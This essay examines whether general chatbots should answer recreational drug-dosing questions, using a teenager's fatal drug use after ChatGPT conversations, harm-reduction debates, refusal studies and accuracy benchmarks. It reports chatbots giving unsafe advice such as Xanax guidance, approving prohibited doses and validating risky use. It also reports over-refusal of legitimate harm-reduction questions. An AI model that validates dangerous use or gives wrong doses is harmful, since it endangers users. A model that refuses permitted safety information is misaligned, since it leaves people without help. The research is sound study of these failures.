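The two sides disagree about the message Nelson sent in November 2023. He asked how much kratom would give him a strong high, and he didn't describe any symptoms or mention a second drug.

A harm-reduction reply could have told him about kratom's risks without naming an amount. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Health Advisory Kratom* (2025), published two years later, contains most of the information such a reply would need. The severe cases and deaths have involved people who also took opioids, benzodiazepines or alcohol. Unregulated products vary widely in strength, and synthetic or highly concentrated ones carry the highest risk of overdose. Kratom can raise the level of other drugs in the body, particularly depressants. Regular use can lead to dependence, with withdrawal symptoms like those of opioids.

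That reply would have named the two drugs that, together with kratom, killed him 18 months later. It might not have saved him, since he later combined kratom and Xanax despite blunt warnings. But in November 2023 he was asking for help to stay safe, and people who ask for that are especially likely to listen to a warning.

It is harder to say whether the reply should also have included an amount. The five principles don't forbid it, because he wasn't combining drugs or asking to increase a dose, and someone who isn't given a number may guess too high. But the health department's point about strength settles the question for kratom, because the same number of grams could be a mild amount of one product and far too much of another. By harm reduction's own standards, the better answer explains why nobody can give him a reliable number.

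Some harm-reduction organisations do give amounts for other drugs. One such drug is GHB, a depressant that people usually take as a liquid, often at parties. The dose that gives the effect they want is only slightly below the dose that makes them lose consciousness. When an AI tool refused outright to tell a counsellor at the San Francisco AIDS Foundation how to use GHB more safely, the counsellor answered the question in the foundation's *Why won't AI give safer use tips for GHB?* (2026) and gave a maximum dose for beginners.

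That ceiling comes with a stern warning from the counsellor that even a small dose of GHB can be fatal when taken with alcohol, benzodiazepines or opioids. The familiar advice to start low and go slow doesn't suit GHB, because taking several small doses close together is unsafe. If someone becomes unresponsive, friends should call emergency services at once and lay the person on their side.

This is close to a firm warning that includes a number. The ceiling applies only to GHB taken alone, and the counsellor doesn't suggest an amount for use with other depressants. Dealers also sell a stronger relative of GHB under the same nickname, so the number is reliable only if the reader knows which drug is in the bottle. A chatbot that repeated the ceiling without that caveat could do harm.

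### Doubts within harm reduction

Harm-reduction workers also disagree about dosing. Phoenix Mohawk Kellye, who founded the training organisation Rebel Harm Reduction, told the psychedelics magazine DoubleBlind that it is "a misconception that harm reduction workers can safely give people dosing advice". I think the best criticism of Nelson's chats from within harm reduction is Virdi's, in the DoubleBlind article *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose*. Virdi argues that ChatGPT copied the movement's nonjudgmental tone but lacked its "relational accountability".

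Accountability here means that a worker knows the person, sees how they are doing and has to live with the consequences of the advice. Kellye thinks a worker could have built a real bond with Nelson in 18 months, and that the bond could have saved his life. A worker who heard him plan a larger dose of cough syrup would presumably have been worried, and Nelson would have noticed the worry.

Joshua White, who founded the psychedelic support line Fireside Project, told Virdi that chatbots "are designed to endlessly validate". White considers validation an important part of harm reduction, but thinks a person can sense when it becomes dangerous. If White is right, a warm tone is a risk even when the reply is factually correct, and training a chatbot to be less judgmental could increase that risk unless it also learns to disagree.

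Rhana Hashemi, a Stanford researcher who founded the drug education group Know Drugs, argues that simplistic "no use" messages destroy trust and that young people then look elsewhere without an adult to guide them. Hashemi doesn't conclude that young people should get less information, but worries about their relying on chatbots too, because "the human layer is missing".

*Harm Reduction Without Humans?*, an article in the online drug-policy magazine Filter, found similar unease. Lana Durjava of the International Network of People Who Use Drugs wants some human supervision of any AI used in harm reduction, and wants people who use drugs involved at every stage. Brenda Curtis, a senior investigator at the US National Institutes of Health, sees promise in a cheap, anonymous tool, but she and her colleagues would not let AI recommend medication or guide a medical detox on its own, which would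 have ruled out the Xanax advice.

Human supervision is hard to combine with anonymity. Someone who uses a chatbot out of shame may not want a stranger reading the conversation, and no organisation could read everything people ask ChatGPT about drugs. Cranstoun, a British charity, tries to get round this with Drugbot, a specialised chatbot it developed with the technology company Substancy. Drugbot, which Paige Hoe of Cranstoun described to Filter as "the doorway, not the destination", steers people towards human services if it detects signs of an overdose risk or a first injection.

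Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano of Substancy, the people behind Drugbot, think general chatbots such as ChatGPT shouldn't answer questions about drug use at all. Their view is closer to that of Rob Eleveld of the Transparency Coalition than to that of *HRIPBench* (2025). *HRIPBench*, a test of chatbots' harm-reduction answers, argues that models should give safe information "without rejecting queries".

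Drugbot refuses some questions too. According to Drink and Drugs News' *Screen time*, it once treated swallowing steroids as less harmful than injecting them, as is true of many other drugs, and failed to account for the danger to the liver. Its makers set it to refuse all questions about steroids and similar drugs until they had given it better information.

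## What people do after a refusal, and whether safety information increases drug use

Each side relies on a prediction about behaviour. Supporters of harm reduction expect people who are refused an answer to look for it somewhere worse, such as a forum or a friend (*displacement*). Supporters of refusal expect a chatbot's answers to lead some people to take drugs they otherwise wouldn't. The evidence on both predictions is thin, and most of it doesn't involve chatbots.

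### How often chatbots refuse

Supporters of the pharmacy argument concede that when they made their case in 2026, nobody had published a study of how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions, where people go after a refusal, or whether refusals lead to better outcomes than harm-reduction answers. They conclude that requiring blanket refusals would mean relying on intuition instead of evidence, but the same objection applies to requiring chatbots to answer.

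The available studies fill only part of this gap. *HRIPBench* reports how often models gave valid answers to questions about drug use. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 99.7% of the questions that called for a number, such as a dose or the time a drug takes to work. Google's Gemma 3 answered 33% of them, and only 6% when the researchers also supplied text from harm-reduction sources. But the researchers told the models to answer in a set format, so some failures may not have been refusals, and someone using an ordinary app might get a different response.

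*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 500 common health questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 19% of them. Claude Fable 5 sent 48.6% to an older model because its safety filter reacted to biological and chemical vocabulary. The 48.6% isn't a refusal rate, since the older model may still answer. The questions also covered subjects such as cancer survival and heart palpitations, not recreational doses. Anthropic had said the filter affected fewer than 5% of sessions, so the study shows that a company's overall figure can be a poor guide to one subject.

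### Where people look for drug information

In April 2026, Triguero Roura and Mauro surveyed 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 for *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (2026). They found that 32% had used a chatbot for questions about drugs or alcohol, and 57% had used Google.

Of the 321 people who had asked a chatbot about drugs, 93% wanted to know about risks and other consequences. About half (156 people, or 16% of the whole sample) had asked for facts about a particular substance. That category covers more than dosing, so the share of the whole sample who had asked a dosing question is probably somewhat lower. Most people who ask chatbots about drugs seem to want information that harm-reduction supporters would give them and that a blanket refusal might withhold.

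About 93% of the chatbot users had also searched Google for drug information, so a search engine would be the obvious place to go if a chatbot refused them. That wouldn't always lead them to a worse source, because search results can include a poison centre's website as well as a bad forum post.

Respondents rated the trustworthiness of chatbots 3.66 out of 5 on drug questions, slightly higher than their general rating of 3.51. That should worry both sides, because people are more likely to act on an answer they trust, whether it correctly warns them of a danger or gives them the wrong dose. The sample came from a paid online panel, whose members probably use chatbots more than most people their age.

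Older research gives some idea of where else people get drug information. *Cannabis-related information sources among US residents*, a national survey of adults of all ages, found that 36% got information about cannabis from friends or family, 34% from websites, 22% from their own experience and only 9% from a health professional. The response rate was 2.9%, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the low figure for professionals is relevant to chatbots that refuse by telling people to see one.

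People at festivals rely on friends even more. *Music festival drug checking*, an evaluation of an Australian pilot, asked patrons about their sources before and after staff tested their drugs. The first figure is the share who used a source, and the second is the share who intended to use it in future.

| Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 59% | 37% |
| Peers | 52% | 38% |
| Drug dealers | 25% | 14% |
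| Health care providers | 15% | 33% |
| Counsellors | 10% | 22% |

This is the most encouraging evidence for harm reduction in the research on information sources. After one useful and presumably nonjudgmental conversation, more patrons said they would go to a professional and fewer said they would ask a dealer. But intentions are easier to change than habits, and these patrons had just spoken to a health worker in person.

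Young people also avoid sources they consider biased. In *Factors Influencing Co‐Use of Tobacco and Cannabis Amongst Young Adults*, a British interview study, some participants looked for cannabis information on official sites, didn't find any and turned to informal advice online. One of them, Jamie, came across a Reddit forum about vaporising cannabis, where he "found a link and ordered one". Harm-reduction supporters fear something similar will happen when chatbots refuse to answer, though no chatbot had refused Jamie.

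Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescent attitudes to illicit drug use, education and support*, also in Britain, wanted help reducing harm, not only advice to abstain. Many were afraid that asking adults would get them into trouble. A chatbot removes much of that fear, so a teenager it refuses may have nobody else they are willing to ask.

Some people could go to a specialised tool. Around 30,000 people used Toxibot, an Argentinian harm-reduction service on WhatsApp, in its first year, according to TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?* Its use rises at weekends, especially during large parties and festivals, which suggests that people consult it close to the time they take drugs. A refusal that referred people to a service like this would be much better than one without a referral.

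### What refused users do next

Nelson left after his first refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how common that is, using conversation logs from 15 models. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a question and sometimes answers it. Kireyev used this variation to compare people who had asked nearly identical risky questions, checking whether they wrote back after the first reply.

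In seven of the thirteen comparisons precise enough to use, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write back. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4o, the model Nelson used, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky questions.

With one model, Koala, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap fell to about 3 points once Kireyev accounted for what they had asked. People who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the reply, so a comparison based only on raw logs would greatly overstate how many departures refusals cause.

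Some people keep trying the chatbot after a refusal instead of going elsewhere, at least at first. In a sample of GPT-3.5 conversations with many repeat users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Other users sent blank messages to make the model try again.

Kireyev's results don't show what people did after they left. They might have searched Reddit, asked a sober friend or gone to bed. The logs also came from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, and covered all kinds of risky requests.

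In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals during mental health conversations. They surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. One user switched to Gemini after ChatGPT refused. Another was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. He said he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

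A third user told a chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he aged. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor, which he found "infantilizing". He also began to wonder what the system would do with this information. Someone who used illegal drugs would have more reason to worry about that.

Only 13 of the users surveyed had been refused while seeking support, so these interviews can't show how common each reaction is. They do show that users can respond to a refusal by moving to another chatbot. If one company refuses to give dosing information and its competitors don't, its users may go to a competitor for it.

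### What naloxone laws did to deaths and drug use

The worry that safety measures encourage risky behavior is called *risk compensation*. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits* notes that people have raised it about seat belts, condoms, and needle exchanges. The most detailed evidence about drugs concerns the overdose medicine naloxone.

Supporters of harm reduction often cite a finding that naloxone access laws, which protect people who prescribe, carry or give naloxone, reduce opioid deaths by 9 to 11%. The estimate comes from *With a Little Help from My Friends*, a working paper by Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017). They used death records from 1999 to 2014, when 27 states and the District of Columbia adopted such laws. They compared the change in deaths after a state adopted a law with the change in states without one at the time.

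In their model, the logarithm of a state's expected deaths in a given year depends on the state, the year and whether the law is in force. The state term accounts for lasting differences, such as a state that always has many deaths. The year term accounts for national changes, such as a new version of a popular painkiller. The third term, *a*, is the law's estimated effect. If *a* is −0.10, the law multiplies expected deaths by e^−0.10, or about 0.905, a fall of about 9.5%.

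Rees and colleagues found little evidence that the laws increased recreational use of prescription painkillers. In the published version, Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) were more cautious about deaths. They put the reduction at 9 to 10% and reported that it seemed to come from states that had acted before 2011.

*The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2022) also compared states that adopted laws at different times, but found more opioid-related emergency visits, more opioid-related theft and no measurable net reduction in deaths. Some of the extra emergency visits may come from people who would have died at home without naloxone. The increase in theft is harder to explain that way, and it is the best evidence here for risk compensation.

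*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* reports an increase of about 1,340 overdose deaths per 300 million people after states passed naloxone laws. Deaths from synthetic opioids, the group that includes fentanyl, rose by almost as much. States may have passed the laws because fentanyl was arriving and deaths were already rising, in which case the laws didn't cause the increase.

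The form of naloxone may explain some of the disagreement. NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) summarises a study of laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone without an individual prescription. Before a nasal spray came out in 2016, these laws increased the supply but didn't change the death rate. Laws adopted afterwards reduced deaths from heroin and other non-synthetic opioids by 39%. Neither the laws nor the spray reduced deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs.

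Local evidence is more favourable. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* examined all 351 Massachusetts municipalities and found that opioid death rates fell over time where pharmacies began supplying naloxone under a standing order, compared with places where they didn't.

Naloxone probably saves lives when people can get it and use it easily, but the 9 to 11% estimate isn't settled. The evidence that naloxone encourages drug use is weak, though Doleac and Mukherjee's results are a reason not to dismiss the idea.

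Naloxone causes sudden withdrawal, which gives people who use opioids another reason not to take more risks when it is nearby. In *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, a small interview study, participants who had experienced this described severe nausea and pain. All the participants denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, although some suspected that other people did. Talking to a friendly chatbot has no such unpleasant effect to deter people, and if anything, Nelson's conversations made drug use more pleasant.

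### Needles, test strips and text

Needle exchanges and drug checking are weaker precedents for chatbots than their supporters suggest. Needle exchanges are well regarded in public health for reducing infections without drawing new people into injecting. But they prevent HIV mainly by replacing a shared needle with a clean one, which a chatbot can't do. Most of the research on them is observational, because few researchers would deny clean needles to a randomly chosen group.

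A fentanyl test strip is closer to a chatbot, because it provides information. At least 46 US states had legalised the strips by August 2024, which shows that legislators accepted the argument for them but not how many deaths they prevented. A chatbot can explain that pills are often counterfeit, but it can't test a particular pill as a strip can.

Research on drug checking is also limited by who it recruits. *Risk reduction behaviours following the detection of unexpected drugs* recruited people who had used one of 22 checking sites in British Columbia in the previous six months. That sample is reasonable for studying what people do after a surprising result, but it can't show whether drug checking makes a hesitant person more willing to try a drug.

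Nearly all of these programmes serve people who already use drugs. Rees and colleagues cite a survey of naloxone programmes in which 82% of the people who received kits were drug users, and most of the rest were users' friends and relatives. ChatGPT answers anyone, including people who are still deciding whether to try a drug for the first time.

Even in naloxone programmes, it's hard to tell how much the information helps. Rees and colleagues describe an evaluation in Massachusetts that found no evidence that formally trained rescuers acted differently from people who had got naloxone through friends, or that they saved more people, so the medicine may matter more than the training. In Pennsylvania, drug users said they had called 911 in 34% of the overdoses they saw before receiving naloxone and training, but only 10% afterwards. Many feared the police, and a successful rescue may have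 made an ambulance seem unnecessary. Still, someone who gets calm advice from a chatbot might also decide not to call.

None of this means that safety information encourages drug use. It means that the record of these programmes can't rule it out for chatbots, and the answer depends heavily on who is asking. Suppose *D* people have already decided to take a drug and *U* people are undecided. Good safety information reduces each user's risk of serious harm by a fraction *e*, but it also leads a fraction *q* of the undecided to take the drug. If all users otherwise face the same risk, the information does more good than harm when

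*q* < (*D* / *U*) × *e* / (1 − *e*)

Say the information reduces the risk by 10%. If four in five people asking have already decided, it would have to tempt more than 44% of the undecided before it did net harm. If only one in five has decided, tempting 3% would be enough. (These numbers are invented, and first-time users may well face a higher risk, which would lower both thresholds.)

The size of *e* in this calculation depends on where people go after a refusal. It is close to zero if they find an equally good warning on a poison centre's website, because the chatbot's warning would add little, but much larger if they find a forum post recommending a dangerous mixture. Nobody has measured *D*, *U*, *e* or *q* for chatbots.

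### A study that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to randomly assign adults to one of two versions of the same chatbot for several months. The first would decline every dosing question and refer the person to a professional. The second would also withhold the dose but explain the dangers, ask what else the person had taken and describe the signs of an overdose. Both would give full emergency advice to anyone who reported symptoms. Researchers should assign people rather than individual questions, because someone who is refused may rephrase the question and get the other version.

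The study would need many people who had never taken the drug they were asking about, since encouragement matters most for them. Researchers would analyse them separately from experienced users, because an average across both groups could hide a benefit to one and a harm to the other.

To measure displacement directly, researchers would send participants a short survey a day after each dosing question, asking whether they had looked elsewhere, and where. Participants could submit what they found, and toxicologists could grade it without knowing which chatbot each participant had used. After one and six months, researchers would ask participants whether they had taken the drug, whether it was their first time, and whether they had combined it with another depressant. With permission, researchers could also check hospital records for overdoses.

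Deaths would be too rare to be the main outcome. If one version reduced six-month deaths from 10 to 8 per 100,000 participants, a standard calculation suggests the study would need about 3.5 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need only about 3,200 in each group for the same chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of participants who combine drugs dangerously. A study of that size would be expensive but feasible, especially with a company's help.

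Kireyev notes that experiments on refusal raise an ethical problem, because researchers have to let a model answer risky questions it would normally refuse. Withholding the dose in both groups avoids the most serious part of this problem, but the study then couldn't settle whether chatbots should ever state an amount, such as the GHB ceiling the San Francisco counsellor gave. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a third group that received recreational doses from a chatbot.

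Other limits would remain:

- People would have to consent in advance, while sober, and knowing that researchers were watching might make them more careful than usual.
- Their chats would contain admissions of illegal drug use, so researchers would need legal protection against handing them to the police.
- An independent panel would have to be able to stop the study if one group had clearly more overdoses.
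- Excluding minors would be sensible, but the results might not apply to teenagers, the group people worry about most.

A cheaper first step would be to combine Kireyev's method with a follow-up survey. Chatbots already refuse some questions and answer nearly identical ones, so researchers could leave the replies unchanged and ask willing users who got either response what they did next. The survey would cover refusals as they currently happen, including badly worded ones, and it would miss people too ill to respond.

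## How accurate chatbot drug answers are, and whether vetted sources would help

A chatbot's safety information reduces harm only if it is correct. Someone wrongly told that two drugs are safe together may be worse off than someone who gets a refusal. Researchers have tested chatbots on over-the-counter painkillers, illegal drugs and general health questions. Chatbots do fairly well on yes-or-no questions about danger but much worse on questions about amounts, which weakens the case for having them answer dosing questions.

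### Why an amount is harder than a fact

Alcohol adds to the effect of Xanax in everyone who takes them together. But the answer to a dosing question depends on the product and the person, and the user often knows too little about either to supply the missing details.

Illegal drugs rarely have a reliable strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powder is somewhere between 20% and 80% pure, and that the drug becomes dangerous at twice the amount that produces the effect people want. Any weight large enough to work at 20% purity is dangerous at 80%. Even with complete information about the pure drug, a chatbot could not give a correct weight.

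The powder may also contain a different drug. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano note in *Curated, Not Scraped* that countries formally reported seven new synthetic opioids to the EU's early warning system in 2024. All seven were nitazenes, a family that includes some opioids stronger than fentanyl.

Tolerance also affects how dangerous a dose is. A daily opioid user may barely feel an amount that would stop a first-time user's breathing, but tolerance fades after a break, so a dose the person used to take can kill them. Nelson had asked ChatGPT about lowering his tolerance to Xanax. If he had succeeded, his earlier experience would have been a less reliable guide to what he could survive.

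Taking other drugs at the same time narrows the margin further, and some drugs, such as GHB, have a narrow margin to begin with. Doctors manage these problems by prescribing a product of known strength, checking what else the patient takes and adjusting the dose later. A chatbot can ask about other drugs, but Nelson probably couldn't have said how strong his kratom was.

### What OpenAI's health scores measure

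OpenAI built HealthBench, its main test of health answers, with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The test has 5,000 realistic medical scenarios and about 48,000 marking criteria, and another model, GPT-4.1, marks the replies. A reply can lose points as well as earn them, so GPT-4o's score of 0 on the hard version doesn't mean every one of its answers was useless.

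The scores below leave out the adjustment for answer length that OpenAI now applies, because OpenAI published the GPT-4o and o3 scores without it. The last column uses only criteria that at least two doctors validated.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard version | Consensus version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 34.3 | 95.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 34.2 | 95.4 |

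By this measure, GPT-6 Astra is far better at health questions than GPT-4o, the model Nelson used. But so was o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about six weeks before he died, while he was still using GPT-4o.

The later scores look flat partly because of the test. OpenAI believes HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends a newer version built around clinicians' questions. After adjustment for length, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 on that version, 4.2 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

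For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI asked doctors to answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A second group of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the first group's and found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context it needed. The finding about context is encouraging, given Craig Smollin's complaint that AI doesn't ask follow-up questions.

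OpenAI also reported that the share of health replies with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't publish the share itself, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how many errors reach the more than 230 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week.

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a less favorable outside test, in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

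All of these figures combine drug questions with other medical questions, so a model could score well overall and still be poor at doses. GPT-5.6 Terra seems to be an example.

### When the answer is on the packet

For some dosing questions, the manufacturer prints the correct answer on the packet. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 such questions, mostly from Reddit, about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen. Typical questions were whether it was too soon for another tablet, or whether two products were safe to take on the same day.

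Two people labelled each proposed dose as allowed, prohibited or impossible to judge, for example because the user hadn't said when they took their last dose. The two agreed on 222 of the 230 doses. The researchers then put every question to eight models five times and counted each model's most common answer.

The models got between 44.8% and 62.2% right. Answering "no" to every question would have scored 49.6%.

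Two models with similar overall accuracy differed in more important ways. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of the model Nelson used, scored 54.3%, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 54.8%. But GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the 114 prohibited doses, while GPT-5.6 Terra approved 17. GPT-5.6 Terra lost most of its marks by being too cautious, either rejecting allowed doses or answering that it couldn't tell. It also recognised 79% of the questions with missing information, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini.

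Newer models seem safer on this kind of question, but approving 17 prohibited doses out of 114 is still a lot when the limits are public and the drugs are among the world's most familiar.

In one of the mistakes, GPT-4o-mini approved a dose of paracetamol that was twice the single-dose limit, because it checked only the daily total. A model has more chances to make this kind of mistake with recreational dosing, where there are fewer rules to check against.

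Users can't easily spot the errors. The models' stated confidence was only slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. GPT-5.6 Terra also gave the same decision in about 94% of its repeated answers, so someone who asks again will usually get the same mistake.

The test is harsh in some respects. It uses the limits on particular products, which can be lower than the general daily maximum for paracetamol, so some of the "prohibited" doses are less alarming than others. The models couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the researchers didn't test GPT-6 Astra, which might well do better. But the test is lenient in one respect, because a user with a packet of tablets at least knows what is in them.

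### Tests on drug use itself

*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, is the newest study of chatbots' harm-reduction advice. In July 2025, the researchers, who included Australian addiction specialists, asked four chatbots 12 questions. Most were about wheel filters, small devices that remove particles and bacteria from a dissolved tablet before someone injects it. The researchers marked the replies against guidance from harm-reduction services.

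Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%. A version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 scored 18%, partly because both refused to explain how to use a filter. Missing information and completely wrong information both received zero points, so the scores measure willingness to answer as well as accuracy.

A wrong answer can be more dangerous than no answer for someone about to inject drugs. DeepSeek called filters "unreliable and unsafe" and discouraged people from using them. Filters reduce the risk of serious infection, so a person who followed this advice and injected anyway would be in more danger. ChatGPT-4o recommended a syringe too small for many tablets, which the researchers also considered harmful.

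GPT-4o therefore gave mostly sound advice on this subject about two months after Nelson's death, despite its record with him. The researchers didn't ask for a dose in any of the 12 questions, and they didn't continue the conversations to see whether the advice got worse.

For *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (NEJM AI, 2026), Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues tested seven public chatbots, some general and some designed for behavioural health. They invented a person with a drinking problem and simulated a week of conversations, using 25 messages based on real Reddit posts. Four clinicians then rated each transcript.

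The chatbots scored highest on empathy, averaging 4.6 out of 5, and lowest on quality of information, averaging 2.7. Every chatbot gave at least one piece of advice that the clinicians considered inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate. A user is more likely to notice the warmth than the errors, and Nelson may have been especially vulnerable to this because he trusted ChatGPT and was affectionate with it.

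The chatbots' average scores ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, so a finding about chatbots in general may not apply to the one somebody is using. The study also covered support for people who want help with drinking, which is easier to discuss safely than how much of a drug to take.

### HRIPBench

*HRIPBench* is much larger and closer to the dosing debate, but it dates from July 2025 and the models it tested are now old. It draws on material from the scientific charity DrugScience, the British government's drug information service Talk to Frank, the health professionals' site Drugs and Me, and the community project TripSit. It used GPT-4o-mini to turn most of this material into questions with answers.

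The 11 models included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, but not GPT-4o. The others came from companies such as Meta, Google and DeepSeek, and two were specialised medical models.

Ten of the models correctly answered 82% to 89% of 1,638 yes-or-no questions about safety limits, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. They erred mostly towards caution. When GPT-4.1 answered yes, it was right 96% of the time, but it said yes to only 78% of the questions where yes was correct. OpenBio, one of the medical models, scored 59% because it answered no to almost every question.

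The models did much worse on 372 questions that called for a number. Their accuracy was often below 60%, even when the researchers accepted answers up to 50% too high or too low, which is a generous tolerance for a drug with a narrow margin between an effective dose and a dangerous one. Only 123 of these questions were about doses, and the rest were about timing and purity, so the result doesn't measure dosing accuracy alone.

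In one of the researchers' examples, o3-mini named an amount of ketamine a third higher than the figure in their source, which they considered a significant safety risk. But the source gave its figure as a minimum ("more than") for a strong recreational effect, so o3-mini's answer was technically consistent with it. Such a minimum is a poor basis for anyone's dose, even when it comes from an approved source.

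The remaining 150 questions asked how risky it is to mix two drugs. The models tended to exaggerate the danger, but they sometimes badly understated it. According to TripSit, mixing opioids and ketamine is dangerous because the person may pass out and choke on vomit. o4-mini called it low risk "under careful medical supervision". None of the questions covered three-drug combinations like the one Nelson took before he died.

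### Disclaimers

The mention of medical supervision, which resembles a disclaimer, made o4-mini's answer worse. People who mix ketamine and opioids at home have no medical supervision, so the answer didn't describe the risk they face. HRIPBench reports that phrases like this were one of the main causes of wrong answers about safety limits.

Etkin and Joralemon worry that disclaimers are disappearing, and they cite a 2025 average of under 1% of AI responses containing one. But when Choo and colleagues ran their test that year, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini still included disclaimers in their replies to the first question. The test found no obvious ones from DeepSeek or Llama.

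So the low average doesn't mean that chatbots had stopped giving disclaimers about injecting drugs. ChatGPT-4o's disclaimer correctly said that the safest option is not to inject, and it suggested contacting local services. But it would not have helped anyone notice that the advice about syringes was wrong.

### Older tests of medicine answers

BMJ Group's *Don’t rely on AI chatbots for accurate, safe drug information, patients warned* summarised an October 2024 study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Researchers asked the chatbot ten common questions about each of the 50 most prescribed drugs in the US. In 26% of the answers they could assess, at least one statement didn't match a reference website, and in 3% no statement did.

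The study's estimate that 22% of answers could lead to death or severe harm comes from 20 answers that the researchers picked because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky. The estimate doesn't account for how likely the harm was, and the experts thought harm was highly likely in 3% of cases.

The completeness of Copilot's answers is more relevant to dosing. Copilot was good at explaining what medicines do, but its answers were only 23% complete when the question was what to consider when taking the drug, compared with 77% on average.

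An even earlier study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, used 70 questions that health professionals had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover in 2023. All three evaluators preferred the doctors' answers to ChatGPT 3.5's. OpenAI's 2026 comparison, which used different questions, favoured OpenAI's model over doctors. Chatbots have improved at medicine in general, so the old error rates aren't reliable estimates for current models.

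### The case for sending drug questions elsewhere

Some people think the solution is a *curated tool*, a separate chatbot that answers drug questions only from sources that experts have chosen and checked. They prefer this to having ChatGPT refuse such questions or answer them better.

Rob Eleveld states the strongest version of the premise. He gives general-purpose models "zero chance" because they learn from false material. If he is right, training a general model to sound more careful won't fix that problem.

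Accurate writing about drugs can still say too little about their safety limits. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) reports that general prose mentions a drug's benefits about twice as often as its safety limits. Labels approved by the US drug regulator don't have this imbalance. A model trained mainly on general prose would therefore be trained on more text about a drug's benefits than about who shouldn't take it. Copilot's incomplete answers fit that pattern, though the finding concerns medicines and isn't direct evidence about recreational drugs.

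Eleveld's "zero chance" still seems too strong. Companies adjust their models after training them on internet text, and OpenAI's doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies. The models in HRIPBench answered most yes-or-no questions correctly without any special sources. Eleveld's view fits the evidence on dose amounts much better than the evidence on general warnings.

Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano make a more detailed argument in an essay that Drug Science published. Both work for Substancy, which helped build Drugbot, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They call scraping, the automatic collection of online text, "a collection method, not an evidence standard". It gathers outdated guidance, myths, jokes and marketing along with good advice, and a chatbot can then present it all in a calm, authoritative voice.

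They are particularly worried that experts may trust that voice too. They cite a 2024 study in which clinicians often gave high ratings to AI answers about substance use and recovery. Some answers in the study were dangerous, giving wrong emergency helplines and supporting detoxing at home.

They also object on grounds of consent, because someone who describes a bad experience on a drug forum is usually asking other users for support and may not want a company to feed the post into a chatbot. Forums also over-represent people who have internet access and feel safe enough to post, so a chatbot that draws on them may have less information about drug use among people who are homeless or afraid of the police.

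Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano want someone to select, check, date and attribute each piece of information, including users' knowledge, before a chatbot uses it. Scraping could still help spot new slang or unexpected harms, as long as a person reviews the findings first. The tool should also have known limits, a plan for when to send people elsewhere, and sources that outsiders can inspect.

That last condition is hard to meet with ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the Xanax dose in Nelson's last conversation to a document and correct it. With a curated tool, someone could find the faulty record, see who approved it and correct it.

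### How Drugbot works

Drugbot, which Cranstoun built with Substancy, is this kind of tool. Substancy's founder described it to TalkingDrugs as a "decision tree of AI models, each specialised in one task". One model sorts the question into a category, such as dosage or ways of taking a drug. Drugbot then answers from its database for that category.

Substancy's database draws on nine sources, including DrugScience, Drugs and Me, and the harm-reduction charity Crew 2000. The sources also include Wikipedia and PsychonautWiki, which volunteers edit. General chatbots were trained on these too, but Substancy's team checks each record before adding it to the database.

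Drugbot also has a safety filter that detects questions whose answers could "encourage or assist" illegal activities such as buying drugs, according to Drink and Drugs News' *Cranstoun launches AI harm reduction chatbot*. The filter uses a narrower definition of assistance than OpenAI does, because Drugbot will still discuss how to use an illegal drug more safely.

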